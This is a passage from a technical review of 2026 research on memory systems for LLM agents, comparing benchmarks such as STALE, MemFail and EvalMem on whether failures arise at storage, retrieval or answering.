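Dan's change of taste is explicit, but *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that a system has to infer. In a same-attribute conflict, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a knock-on conflict, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The injury is a fact about health, but it means the system can no longer safely rely on the memory about commuting.

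A language model drafted the old and new statements for 400 such scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers placed the two statements in separate conversations within a history of up to 150,000 tokens. They asked three questions about each scenario, illustrated here with the cyclist:

- The direct question is whether the user still commutes by bicycle.
- The false-premise question asks for a maintenance plan, since the user rides every day.
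- The practical question asks for a commute plan for this week and mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

The table gives the percentage of responses that reflected the user's current situation. The last three rows are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini, while the other rows are models that read the conversations directly.

| System | Direct: same attribute | Direct: knock-on | False premise: same attribute | False premise: knock-on | Practical: same attribute | Practical: knock-on | Overall |
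|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

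Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the same-attribute changes when asked directly, but rejected the false premise only 30% of the time. The model could evidently find and interpret the new statement, so most of these errors are use failures.

Chao and colleagues examined each step in LightMem. When a new statement arrived, the system's search for related memories found the old one 60.5% of the time. The system judged that only 3.3% of those old memories needed an update, so both versions stayed in the store. For the direct questions, the new evidence was among the top 20 results 77.5% of the time, but 56.1% of those answers were still wrong. The corresponding error rate for the false-premise questions was 99.0%. Chao and colleagues conclude that recall was not the problem. That conclusion is a little too strong, since the new evidence was missing from the top 20 for nearly a quarter of the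 direct questions, and the old memory ranked first for 88.2% of them.

Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to settle conflicts when the system saves a new statement. It searches for affected memories on related subjects too, so a leg injury leads to a check of the commuting records. A language model marks each affected memory as current, outdated, replaced or unresolved, and only current memories can support an answer. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but remained well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the practical questions.

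Every scenario in STALE contains an outdated memory, so the benchmark would not penalize a system that discarded old memories too readily. *PACMI* (2026) describes a smaller benchmark that guards against this by placing the outdated records beside a related memory that is still valid, and by asking about the past as well as the present. Some of STALE's inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the expected conclusion is that the user has moved, though a holiday would explain the scorpion equally well.

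### Separating failures in the store, the search and the answer

Shi, Tang and Tung (2026), in *A-TMA*, use the term "ghost memory" for old and current facts that remain mixed together from the store through to the answer. Deleting the old fact is no cure, because it may be the right answer to a question about the past. They separate the failures with three checks:

- In the store, both the old and the current value should be present, with a label or link that shows which one replaced the other.
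- In the search results, the evidence should support the state the question asks about. If the right record is missing from the candidates, the search failed to find it. If it is there but ranks behind the wrong version, the ranking failed.
- In the answer, the model should use the right state when the evidence for it is in the prompt. If it doesn't, the fault belongs to the answering step.

The LTP benchmark inserts 400 pairs of old and new facts into ten long conversations. Each pair has one question about the old value and one about the current value, for 800 questions in total. The table shows the percentage scores of five existing systems at successive steps.

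| System | Both values in the store | Evidence for the requested state retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.7 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| InsideOut | 100.0 | 23.9 | 11.7 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 71.1 | 52.4 |
| SeCom | 99.0 | 86.4 | 65.5 |
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 91.6 | 78.7 |

Mem0 and InsideOut had similarly low scores for different reasons. Mem0 almost never kept both values, so better search could not have raised its score much. InsideOut kept both but rarely retrieved the right one. SeCom retrieved good evidence but lost about 21 points at the answering step. These differences between steps are rough, because each step's score is a separate total that does not track individual questions. The answering model also had only 3 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably lose less at the answering step.

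A-TMA extends an existing memory system. It marks old records as replaced and links them to their successors, chooses evidence based on whether the question is about the past or the present, and labels each record in the prompt as current, historical or part of a change. In one test, a user had reported sleeping 5 hours a night and later 7, and the model was asked for the earlier figure. It received both records and answered 7 hours without the labels and 5 with them.

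Adding A-TMA raised accuracy on LTP from 11.7% to 66.2% for InsideOut, from 52.4% to 63.5% for Graphiti and from 78.7% to 81.8% for A-Mem. Graphiti improved only on questions about the current value, from 48.0% to 72.0%, and slipped from 56.8% to 55.0% on questions about the old value. Results on ordinary long conversations were mixed. On questions about time, the word overlap between Graphiti's answers and the reference answers rose from 0.03 to 0.17, but the share of its answers that an LLM judge marked correct fell from 37.1% to 31.8%. Shi and colleagues also removed one component at a time, but their description of that experiment doesn't match their table, so it is unclear which parts of A-TMA matter most.

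### Telling conflict from distraction

In practice, a passage conflicts with the gold evidence if someone who read only that passage would give a different answer to the question. A passage that is merely on the same topic is a distracting passage. Cattan and colleagues make the same distinction. For example, if the question is when the Titanic set sail and the gold passage gives 10 April 1912, a passage recording that the ship anchored at Queenstown on 11 April is distracting rather than conflicting, because it doesn't answer the question.

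Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. When the four were the newest version of a fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B both answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

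The experiment doesn't compare conflict with strong distraction, because the unrelated statements shared no content words with the question. It also combines conflict between the outdated and newer statements with conflict between the newer statements and the models' training. Many of the outdated values were true in the real world, so the models' training supported the outdated answer. For example, the outdated value for the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* was Pierre Beaumarchais, while the "newer" statement named Thomas Kyd.

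Several cases blur the line between conflict and distraction:

- Chunking can create an apparent conflict. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's short snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different things, such as company divisions and the first cars.
- The same record can be either, depending on the question. The statement that someone sleeps 7 hours is the right answer for today and a rival answer for last year. With a date attached, it is only a related fact when the question is about last year.
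- A passage can undermine an answer without offering another. The broken leg in STALE gives no answer to whether the user cycles to work, so the test would class it as a distracting passage. The old memory does give an answer, and that answer is now wrong.

The test therefore works better if an investigator first restores each passage's subject and date, and also checks whether the passage would make another retrieved answer untrue. Without this check, a filter built to remove distracting passages could delete the passage about the broken leg and keep the one about cycling.

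## MemFail: memory systems that lose facts when they summarise, store or retrieve

In Shi and colleagues' test, Mem0 almost never kept both the old and the new value of a fact. The test didn't show whether the loss happened when Mem0 shortened the conversation or when it updated its records. Garg and colleagues built MemFail, published in May 2026, to tell such losses apart. They gave invented facts to four memory systems and checked each system's store, search results and final answers.

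### Three operations and four failures

MemFail treats every memory system as a combination of three operations. Let H be a conversation, M the records already in the store, and Q a later question.

- Summarise turns H into H′, a shorter version with the information worth keeping.
- Store combines H′ with M to produce an updated store, M′. It may add, merge or overwrite records, or change nothing.
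- Retrieve uses Q to select R, the records from M that go into the prompt.

Each operation has its own kind of failure, and the model that writes the answer adds a fourth:

- In a summary failure, the system drops or distorts an important detail, as when "deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts".
- In a storage failure, new information doesn't enter the store properly. The system may keep an outdated record or reject a compatible fact as a contradiction, as with Dan's pizza and burgers.
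- In a retrieval failure, the search misses the needed records or returns ones that resemble the question but don't fit it.
- A reasoning failure is a use failure under another name, and Garg and colleagues don't count it against the memory system.

Summary and storage failures are both write-time losses, so better search can't repair them.

### Five datasets

Each MemFail dataset makes one or two of the operations difficult. No dataset contains a fact that changes, so MemFail doesn't test for outdated records, although its definition of a storage failure includes them.

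| Dataset | What the system receives | What the questions require | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-Facts (Easy) | 100 short essays, each with a rule stated in one sentence | Deciding whether the rule applies in a given situation | Summarising |
| Conditional-Facts (Hard) | The same kind of rule, spread over three separated sentences | The same | Summarising |
| Coexisting-Facts | Two to five compatible preferences in each of 100 categories | Naming all the preferences in a category | Storing and retrieving |
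| Persona-Retrieval | 100 essays, each about one named person | Recalling a detail, or admitting that nothing is known about someone else | Storing |
| Long-Hop | 92 chains of two to four linked facts | Following a chain from its first fact to its last | Retrieving |

In one Conditional-Facts essay, a negotiator called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The question is whether he would draw a map now, when he has been meditating. The right answer is no, but if a system stored only "Sylas draws elaborate maps", its memory would support a yes. In the hard version, no sentence states the whole rule. An essay about Gideon mentions in one place that he paints tiny sailboats inside teacups, in another that childhood keepsakes make him nostalgic, and in a third that he usually does the painting in such moods.

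In a Coexisting-Facts example, a user says in three separate conversations that they like fedoras, beanies and bucket hats. The question asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather. A system fails if it replaces one preference with another, or if it keeps all three but retrieves only two.

Language models wrote the datasets, and Garg and colleagues checked every entry by hand. They warn that the phrasing may be narrower than in real use. Each dataset is only about 7,000 to 30,000 tokens, so it would fit in one prompt, whereas a store built up over months would have many more records competing for the top places in a search. But the tasks are designed to provoke failures, and everyday questions may depend less often on an exact condition. The error rates therefore don't estimate how often deployed systems fail, though they can show how designs differ.

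### How MemFail assigns a failure

A system needs three functions to take the test: one to save a conversation, one to return the top k records for a question, and one to list everything in the store. The list allows an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, to look for a fact even when the search didn't return it. The same model answers the questions. For each fact that a question needs, the judge works through four checks and stops at the first one that fails:

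1. Is any trace of the fact in the store? If not, it is a storage error.
2. Does the stored version keep the critical detail? If not, it is a summary error.
3. Did the search return it? If not, it is a retrieval error.
4. Did the answering model use it correctly? If not, it is a reasoning error.

One essay says that Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The model was asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, and the correct answer was no. The retrieved records mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart, but not the threshold. The model answered that he probably wouldn't, but might do a small related task. Garg and colleagues classify the lost threshold as a summary failure.

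The storage check comes first even though a system summarises before it stores. Most of the systems do both in a single call, so only the final store is visible. If a fact is missing from the store, the summary may have left it out or the storage step may have rejected it. Garg and colleagues count both cases as storage errors by convention. Telling them apart would require a record of H′, the summary before it reaches the store.

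Garg and colleagues try to reduce the overlap by making the storage check permissive, so that even a badly compressed fact, or one attached to the wrong person, counts as present. But in the paper's appendix, only the judge's instructions for Conditional-Facts (Hard) work this way. On the easy version, a stored fact must keep its condition to pass the storage check. A system that keeps Sylas's maps and drops the negotiation should therefore get a storage error on the easy version and a summary error on the hard one. The paper's code repository lists the easy version under storage and retrieval, whereas the paper itself presents both versions as tests of summarising.

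The failure types are also hard to tell apart in the paper's own examples. A character called Pixel watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill, but the store kept the windowsill and lost the word "only". Garg and colleagues call this a storage failure, although it closely resembles the loss of Thorne's threshold.

MemFail checks its judge against 100 examples labelled by hand, which gave 364 labels because some questions need several facts. The judge agreed with 358 of them, or 98.4%. All six disagreements were between neighbouring categories, four between storage and summary and two between summary and retrieval. Agreement was 97.2% on the 214 facts that people labelled as failures. The judge evidently applies the categories much as people do, but this agreement can't show that the categories separate the two operations inside a system. The sample contained no reasoning errors, so it doesn't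 test that label.

Some reasoning errors are debatable. Marek gives a carved coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. A friend of eight years asked whether Marek would give them the coin, and the model replied "Probably — but not guaranteed". The grading required a yes. But under the rule, a long friendship makes someone eligible for a coin without guaranteeing one, and the stored record described Marek as "usually" ready to give it. The condition is met in 32 of the easy questions and 49 of the hard ones, so a cautious model could lose points on any of those whose rule is worded this way.

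### Each design fails differently

Garg and colleagues compared the four memory systems with a baseline called Verbatim-RAG, which saves each conversation unchanged as one record. Because it doesn't summarise or update anything, it can't make summary or storage errors.

| System | What it stores | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Short separate facts, which a language model adds, updates or deletes | Good on Coexisting-Facts; weak on linked facts; saved too few details from long essays |
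| A-MEM | Long descriptive notes with links between them | Fewer summary errors, but no gain on retrieval tasks and a high token cost |
| StructMem | A graph of people, things and the relations between them | Good on Long-Hop and Conditional-Facts; very poor on Coexisting-Facts |
| SimpleMem | Compressed records in a flat list | Lost details on Conditional-Facts (Hard) and Persona-Retrieval |
| Verbatim-RAG | Whole conversations | Best on Conditional-Facts; weakest on Long-Hop and Coexisting-Facts |

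The paper lists SimpleMem as storing text verbatim in its summary of the designs, but describes it as compressing text in its literature review. The results fit compression, since a verbatim store couldn't have lost the details.

Mem0's language model must issue a separate command for each change to the store. It handled the one-sentence preferences well but issued too few commands for essays of 10 to 15 sentences, so many details never entered the store. StructMem's graph links an event to its cause, which helps with rules and chains. Garg and colleagues suggest that breaking everything into entities and relations makes longer ideas harder to represent.

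The Mem0 results may already be out of date. In Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company says it replaced the add, update and delete step with one that only adds, because overwriting sometimes erased key information. That should stop Mem0 from deleting a compatible preference, but it also keeps outdated facts beside current ones. The change wouldn't necessarily help with long essays, where the problem was saving too little. The company reports that its score on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, rose from 71.4 to 92.5. The same release added keyword search and matching by name, so the rise can't be credited to the new storage step alone.

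In the hand-labelled sample, which pools all systems and datasets, 106 of the 214 failures were retrieval errors, 56 were storage errors and 52 were summary errors. These proportions depend on the datasets sampled, since each one provokes particular errors. *EvalMem* (2026) also found that retrieval failures were the most frequent across seven memory systems, though other studies attribute most failures to other steps.

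### More records and stronger models

Raising the number of retrieved records from 5 to 20 helped mainly on Coexisting-Facts, where retrieving more records can bring more of the stored preferences into the prompt. It helped little where most errors came from summarising, because no stored record contained the missing detail.

Reasoning errors stayed rare at every setting except on Persona-Retrieval questions about people missing from the system's memory. On those questions, more records meant more descriptions of other people, which acted as distracting passages. The answering model sometimes wrote that it didn't remember the person and then based its answer on someone else's habits. All four systems still did well on these questions.

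Changing the language model inside the memory system did little to improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, partly because stronger models wrote longer records. Garg and colleagues conclude that architecture limits these systems, not model intelligence. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, since at least three of the four models they tried (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) are small, cheap models.

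Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, found that accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the memories. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote notes on the same 48 invented histories, then answered questions from both sets of notes. Llama answered 47.5% correctly from Qwen's notes and 37.6% from its own. Qwen answered 47.2% correctly from its own notes and 33.9% from Llama's. In a trial run, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the required evidence and Llama's 64.5%. The two models are about the same size, so a model's general strength may be a poor guide to how well it takes notes.

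### Faithful storage against findable storage

Verbatim-RAG's results show the main trade-off in MemFail. Keeping the whole conversation preserves Thorne's threshold and Sylas's negotiation, but it doesn't connect facts that arrived separately.

One MemFail question asks which hats to pack, but the user's statements about fedoras and beanies never use the word "hat". A system that rewrites them as hat preferences makes them easier to find together. In Long-Hop, one chain says that Carlos adores rainy afternoons, that rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and that banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The question asks what he ends up doing on the afternoons he adores, which closely matches the first fact but shares little with the third except his name. In the paper's example, the search returned the first fact and a record about a different person's scarves. MemFail searches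 once per question, so the model can't use the first fact to look for the second.

The baseline may do poorly on Long-Hop partly because its records are too large. The paper's main text describes each fact as arriving separately, but according to the appendix, the test puts facts from different chains into the same conversation. If the appendix is right, one embedding has to represent several unrelated facts, and storing each sentence separately would reduce the problem.

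Among the other systems too, those that stored more tokens per memory tended to do worse on Coexisting-Facts, which Garg and colleagues attribute to blurred embeddings. On Persona-Retrieval and Conditional-Facts (Hard), longer records generally helped because they left room for the details. Garg and colleagues therefore propose adjusting record length to the kind of information, and storing linked events in a graph and personal details in a flat list, but they tested neither idea.

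*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses one side of the trade-off as an inequality:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

X is the original text, Z is the compressed version and A is the answer to a future question. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that compression can never add information about the answer, and the system has to compress before the question is asked. The inequality covers only one side of the trade-off, because the search may be unable to find text that still contains the answer.

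Goyal and Ray measured both sides. Their histories use random codes as answers, so a model can't have learned them in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The full history in the prompt | 71 | 91 |
| The top eight verbatim chunks | 53 | 56 |
| Notes written by the same model | 38 | 47 |
| A graph with fixed fields | 85 | 99 |

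To locate the loss of accuracy, Goyal and Ray gave the models first the correct stored item and then the original event. They attributed an error to retrieval if the stored item fixed the answer, and to writing to memory if only the original event did. Writing caused 80% of the notes' shortfall and retrieval only 6%. For the chunks, retrieval caused 81%, and the stored text lost almost nothing. The search used no keywords or reranker, so a better one would probably reduce the loss for chunks. The graph did best because its fields were taken from the events in the test, an advantage that a general assistant wouldn't have.

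*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found a similar pattern in errors about where information came from. Storage losses grew as systems compressed more, but models misread what they had retrieved at a roughly constant rate.

Verbatim storage does much better in some other tests than in MemFail. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compared two versions of a memory system that used the same search, reranker and answering model and differed only in what they stored. One stored 512-character chunks of the conversation, and the other stored facts that a language model had extracted, each with a short quotation. The table gives scores in percent.

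| Test | Verbatim chunks | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (699 questions) | 43.9 | 28.0 |
| LongMemEval-S (500 questions) | 67.4 | 45.4 |
| Invented conversations with multi-step questions | 25 | 81.0 |

Extracted facts did better than verbatim chunks only on the invented conversations, where An had planted each fact as a single clean statement that matched the extraction format. Coexisting-Facts and Long-Hop resemble that test because their facts are also self-contained sentences. MemFail therefore probably overstates how much verbatim storage hurts performance in ordinary conversation, where facts are stated less neatly. An's pipeline also used a reranker and smaller chunks than Verbatim-RAG. A stronger extraction model didn't close the gap on LoCoMo, which supports Garg and colleagues' doubts about relying on better models. The one clear drawback of verbatim chunks was that the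 system was worse at declining questions it couldn't answer.

A system can also keep both the extracted facts and the raw dialogue. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking How to Remember*, found that searching extracted facts located the right evidence more accurately than searching the raw dialogue, but the facts lost 14.5% more of the words in the reference answers. Their system, TriMem, searches the facts and then follows a link from each one to its source dialogue, so the answering model can still read conditions that the summary dropped. On LongMemEval, TriMem scored 82.8% and SimpleMem 76.9%. TriMem also builds profiles of people and tunes its own prompts, but accuracy fell noticeably when Sun and colleagues removed the raw dialogue. An's mixed store, which ranked facts and chunks together, scored 42.5% on LoCoMo, no better than chunks alone. The facts seem to be more useful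 as an index to the dialogue than as additional text.

Keeping the original also makes later repairs possible. Goyal and Ray tried to rebuild notes so that a new model could use them as well as its own. Rewriting the existing notes did not restore 90% of that performance in any of the 48 histories. When rebuilding the notes from the original history, Qwen reached 90% in 34 of the 48, while Llama ran out of output space every time. Goyal and Ray recommend keeping an encrypted copy of the original history, with limited access and a deletion schedule, because it preserves private details that a summary might have left out.

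## Three studies that disagree about whether agent memory fails at retrieval or at use

Retrieval errors were the largest group in the sample that Garg and colleagues labelled by hand, but their datasets were designed to provoke particular errors. Three other studies from 2026 examined where memory systems fail on more general questions about long conversations, and they disagree. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, by Boqin Yuan, Yue Su and Kun Yao (March), and *EvalMem* (September) both attribute most wrong answers to retrieval. *MemTrace*, by Long, Chen and colleagues (June), reported that when a system failed, the evidence was within reach about ten times as often as it was out of reach, so the main problem was using it. This benchmark is unrelated to the method of the same name by Deng and colleagues.

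### Nine combinations of storing and searching

Yuan and colleagues built nine simple memory systems by combining three ways of storing conversations with three ways of searching them. The first storage method keeps the raw conversation in chunks of three turns, with speaker names and times. The second extracts separate facts and updates existing records, as Mem0 does. The third compresses each session into one paragraph.

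The search uses embeddings, BM25, or a hybrid in which GPT-5.2 chooses five records from the ten best of each method. In every case, GPT-5 mini writes the answer from five records. The test uses LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions, which cover ten conversations of about 600 turns each.

An LLM judge classified the wrong answers. It labeled an error a use failure if at least one relevant record reached the model, and a retrieval failure if the retrieved records did not contain enough information. The remaining errors, at most 1.4% of questions, were answers that contradicted the retrieved records. The table gives percentages of all questions.

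| Stored as | Search | Correct | Retrieval failure | Use failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | Embedding | 77.9 | 15.8 | 5.4 |
| Raw chunks | BM25 | 59.2 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Raw chunks | Hybrid | 81.1 | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| Extracted facts | Embedding | 72.2 | 21.2 | 5.9 |
| Extracted facts | BM25 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 3.9 |
| Extracted facts | Hybrid | 77.3 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| Session summaries | Embedding | 70.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
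| Session summaries | BM25 | 62.7 | 29.8 | 6.4 |
| Session summaries | Hybrid | 73.3 | 18.2 | 7.1 |

Retrieval failures occur on 11% to 46% of questions, and use failures on 4% to 8%. Use failures therefore make up a larger share of errors as the search improves, from about 8% with extracted facts and BM25 to 33% with raw chunks and hybrid search.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the storage method matters much less than the search method. They write that the storage method changes accuracy by only 3 to 8 points under any one search method, but in their table the gap under BM25 is 13.3 points, between summaries (62.7%) and extracted facts (49.4%). The gap is 7.8 points under each of the other two search methods.

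The search methods differ by 20 points when averaged across storage methods, and the storage methods differ by about 6 when averaged across search methods, so the general conclusion holds for these nine systems. But it depends on BM25's poor results. Replacing embedding search with the hybrid gained only 3 to 5 points, while replacing session summaries with raw chunks gained 7.8 points under either of those searches. A developer who already uses embedding search and stores summaries would therefore have gained more by storing raw chunks than by switching to hybrid search. The comparison between stores is also confounded, as in chunk-size experiments, because five facts, five chunks and five session summaries contain very different amounts of text.

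People checked the judge's labels on 200 wrong answers and agreed with 176 of them. They found 39 use failures, 16 of which the judge had labeled as retrieval failures. The judge also labeled seven retrieval failures as use failures. It therefore undercounts use failures a little, but the human labels still include 154 retrieval failures, about four times the number of use failures.

The definition of a use failure has the opposite effect on the count, because it includes some cases where the search missed a necessary record. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about how many days a remote shutter release for a camera took to arrive. The answer, five days, requires two records, the order on 5 February and the arrival on 10 February. The search returned the order and other records about photography, but the arrival fell below the cutoff, and the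 agent answered with something about selling an old tripod. Under the rule of Yuan and colleagues, this is a use failure because one relevant record reached the model, although no model could have worked out the answer from that record.

Li and colleagues then built a search that breaks a question into the facts needed to answer it and keeps looking for records it has not yet returned. On LongMemEval-S, this raised accuracy from 72.4% to 82.2% with the same store and answering model. At least in that system, many errors came from an incomplete set of records, although a "one relevant record" rule could attribute them to the model.

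### Separate tests of the store, the search and the answer

*EvalMem* examines seven existing memory systems, including MemoryOS, EverMemOS and MemBox. GPT-4o mini answers from the ten records that each system's own search returns. For every question, the software then runs three separate checks:

- The encoding check searches the store for the needed fact and reports whether it is present, missing, ambiguous or wrong.
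- The retrieval check looks at the ten returned records. It reports a defect if the fact is in the store but not among them, if it ranks below fifth, or if the evidence makes up less than 20% of the returned text.
- The generation check is an oracle test. The answering model receives only the gold evidence, and the check reports a defect if it still answers wrongly.

A wrong answer can have several labels, but if the fact is missing from the store, the answer isn't also labeled a search failure. For questions the conversation doesn't answer, the checks look for false or misleading records and for cases where the model answered but should have declined. The table gives averages over the seven systems. Each defect column shows wrong answers with that defect as a percentage of all questions.

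| Test | Questions | Correct | Retrieval defects | Encoding defects | Generation defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 1,986 | 68.1 | 22.1 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| LongMemEval-S | 500 | 73.4 | 18.3 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| DynaMem-Bench | 962 | 60.8 | 25.9 | 9.7 | 5.0 |

Retrieval defects were also the largest group in each of the seven systems. When GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o mini, generation defects on LoCoMo fell from 6.5% to 4.6% and retrieval defects from 22.1% to 20.2%. The better model thus reduced both rates by 1.9 percentage points, which removed about 29% of the generation defects but only 9% of the retrieval defects.

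DynaMem-Bench is a new test in which a simulated user talks to each system over ten sessions, during which facts such as the user's city change. Average accuracy on the facts that changed fell from 63.0% before the change to 51.5% after it. EverMemOS, which adds new records without replacing old ones, had the largest drop, 17.6 points.

The encoding check needs a better search than the systems it tests use. If a system stores a fact in words that are hard to match, and the checker's search also misses the record, the checker will wrongly report that the system never saved the fact and count a retrieval failure as an encoding failure. To measure this risk, the researchers put the LoCoMo conversations into a store turn by turn, so the evidence was certain to be there. A plain embedding search using only the question found it for 70.2% of the 1,540 answerable questions.

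They then gave the checker a more thorough search, which looks by meaning, by keyword, and by the names, dates and topics involved, then reranks the results and repeats for up to four rounds. The checker also adds the known evidence to its query, which a memory system in actual use could never do. Together these changes raised the share found to 95.6%. Adding the evidence to the query helped most, raising the share to 88.7% even with the plain search.

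That test used the original dialogue. Real memory stores contain extracted facts and compressed summaries, whose wording can differ a lot from the evidence, so the checker probably misses somewhat more than 4.4% there. Some of the 7.7% classified as encoding defects may therefore be facts that a system did store, and reclassifying them would add to the retrieval count.

One LoCoMo question illustrates the three checks. It asks what Melanie's hand-painted bowl is a reminder of, and the expected answer is art and self-expression. MemBox replied that the meaning was not specified. The encoding check showed that MemBox had stored the right fragment, and the retrieval check showed that none of the ten returned records contained it. The model answered correctly when given the evidence, so *EvalMem* records only a retrieval defect. The source is a remark by another speaker, Caroline, about "my hand-painted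 bowl", so the question seems to name the wrong person, which may explain why the search returned records about Melanie's paintings.

On LoCoMo, retrieval defects total 22.1 points, of which 12.0 come from records the search failed to return and 2.0 from misleading records returned for unanswerable questions. In the remaining 8.1, the evidence reached the model but ranked below fifth or was surrounded by too much other text. The 12.0 is uncertain because an appendix table for the same setting gives only 5.0% for records not returned, and the paper does not explain the difference.

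To test a repair, the researchers added an index called MemWiki to each system. They built it only from that system's own records, with extracted facts, tags and likely questions that point back to the originals. Average accuracy on LoCoMo rose by 2.5 points and retrieval defects fell by 3.2. This is good evidence that the search caused some of the errors. The improvement covers only a small part of the 22.1%, though a better index might recover more.

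Returning more records did not help beyond a point. Increasing the number from ten to twenty raised the share of answerable questions whose evidence was in the prompt from 65.2% to 71.8%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 65.9%.

### The same fact under different conditions

Long and colleagues follow single facts through a growing conversation history. They took 635 facts about 20 users from an existing dataset and asked about each fact at up to eight points in time. For example, one question asks what a user's job is now, another what it was earlier, and a third how it has changed. Another 200 items cover facts that the user never mentioned and facts that the question misstates.

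The study covers 13 systems: three models that read the whole history in the prompt, four RAG systems over the raw conversation, and six memory systems. All but the three long-context models used GPT-4o mini to write the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems, averaged over the first two points in time ("early") and the last two ("late").

| System | Current state: early | Late | Earlier state: early | Late | How it changed: early | Late |
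|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B, full history | 68.8 | 32.7 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 66.0 | 39.7 | 59.6 | 47.1 | 31.5 | 11.0 |
| Embedding search | 65.7 | 43.4 | 59.3 | 47.5 | 19.7 | 9.4 |
| HippoRAG 2, search over a graph | 69.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 50.9 | 33.0 | 13.4 |
| SimpleMem | 60.4 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 44.8 | 40.1 | 17.3 |
| Mem-T | 58.9 | 40.4 | 59.8 | 47.3 | 47.2 | 19.8 |
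| Mem0 | 50.1 | 31.5 | 37.5 | 29.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Every system did worse late in the history, and questions about change were the hardest. Late in the history, HippoRAG 2 scored best on questions about current and earlier states, but Mem-T, which learns its search policy through reinforcement learning, scored best on change. Mem0 lost only 1.5 points on change because its score on those questions was already very low.

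Qwen3.5's fall from 49.0% to 6.7% is the clearest use failure in the table. The model reads the conversation directly, so the fact can't have been dropped by a summary or missed by a search. Long and colleagues suggest that old and new mentions of a fact compete with a growing number of unrelated sessions.

The late scores cover both old and fairly new facts, because each fact enters the test after its first mention. A fact first mentioned shortly before the seventh point, for example, still counts as late. The comparison is therefore closer to one between short and long histories than to one between new and old facts.

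### Declining to answer and correcting the question

A memory system should decline to answer when a user asks about something they never mentioned. If the question contains a false premise, such as when a user who has told the system about a dog asks for the name of their cat, the system should use what it remembers to correct them. Long and colleagues found that systems that are good at declining can be poor at correcting false premises. The table gives the percentages.

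| System | Never mentioned: declined | False premise: corrected | False premise: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 99.3 | 14.6 | 82.5 |
| A-Mem | 97.4 | 20.1 | 78.3 |
| REMem | 94.0 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| BM25 over raw text | 96.4 | 76.7 | 20.3 |
| Embedding search over raw text | 95.6 | 68.3 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 90.3 | 79.8 | 15.2 |

Mem0 rarely invented anything in either case, but it treated false premises and missing facts in much the same way. It would score very high on a test that only checked for made-up answers.

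In a check of 40 false-premise questions from one user, Mem0's top three results included a highly relevant record for 32. When Long and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash as the answering model, the share of false premises corrected with Mem0 rose from 14.6% to 59.8%. Only the answering model had changed, so this is strong evidence of a use failure.

HippoRAG 2 instead fell from 80.2% to 69.9% with the same replacement. It fell much further, to 33.8%, with the standard prompt the researchers used to compare systems on equal terms. Results on false premises therefore depend heavily on the combination of prompt and model, and are weaker evidence about the memory design than a ranking of systems would suggest.

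### Evidence within reach

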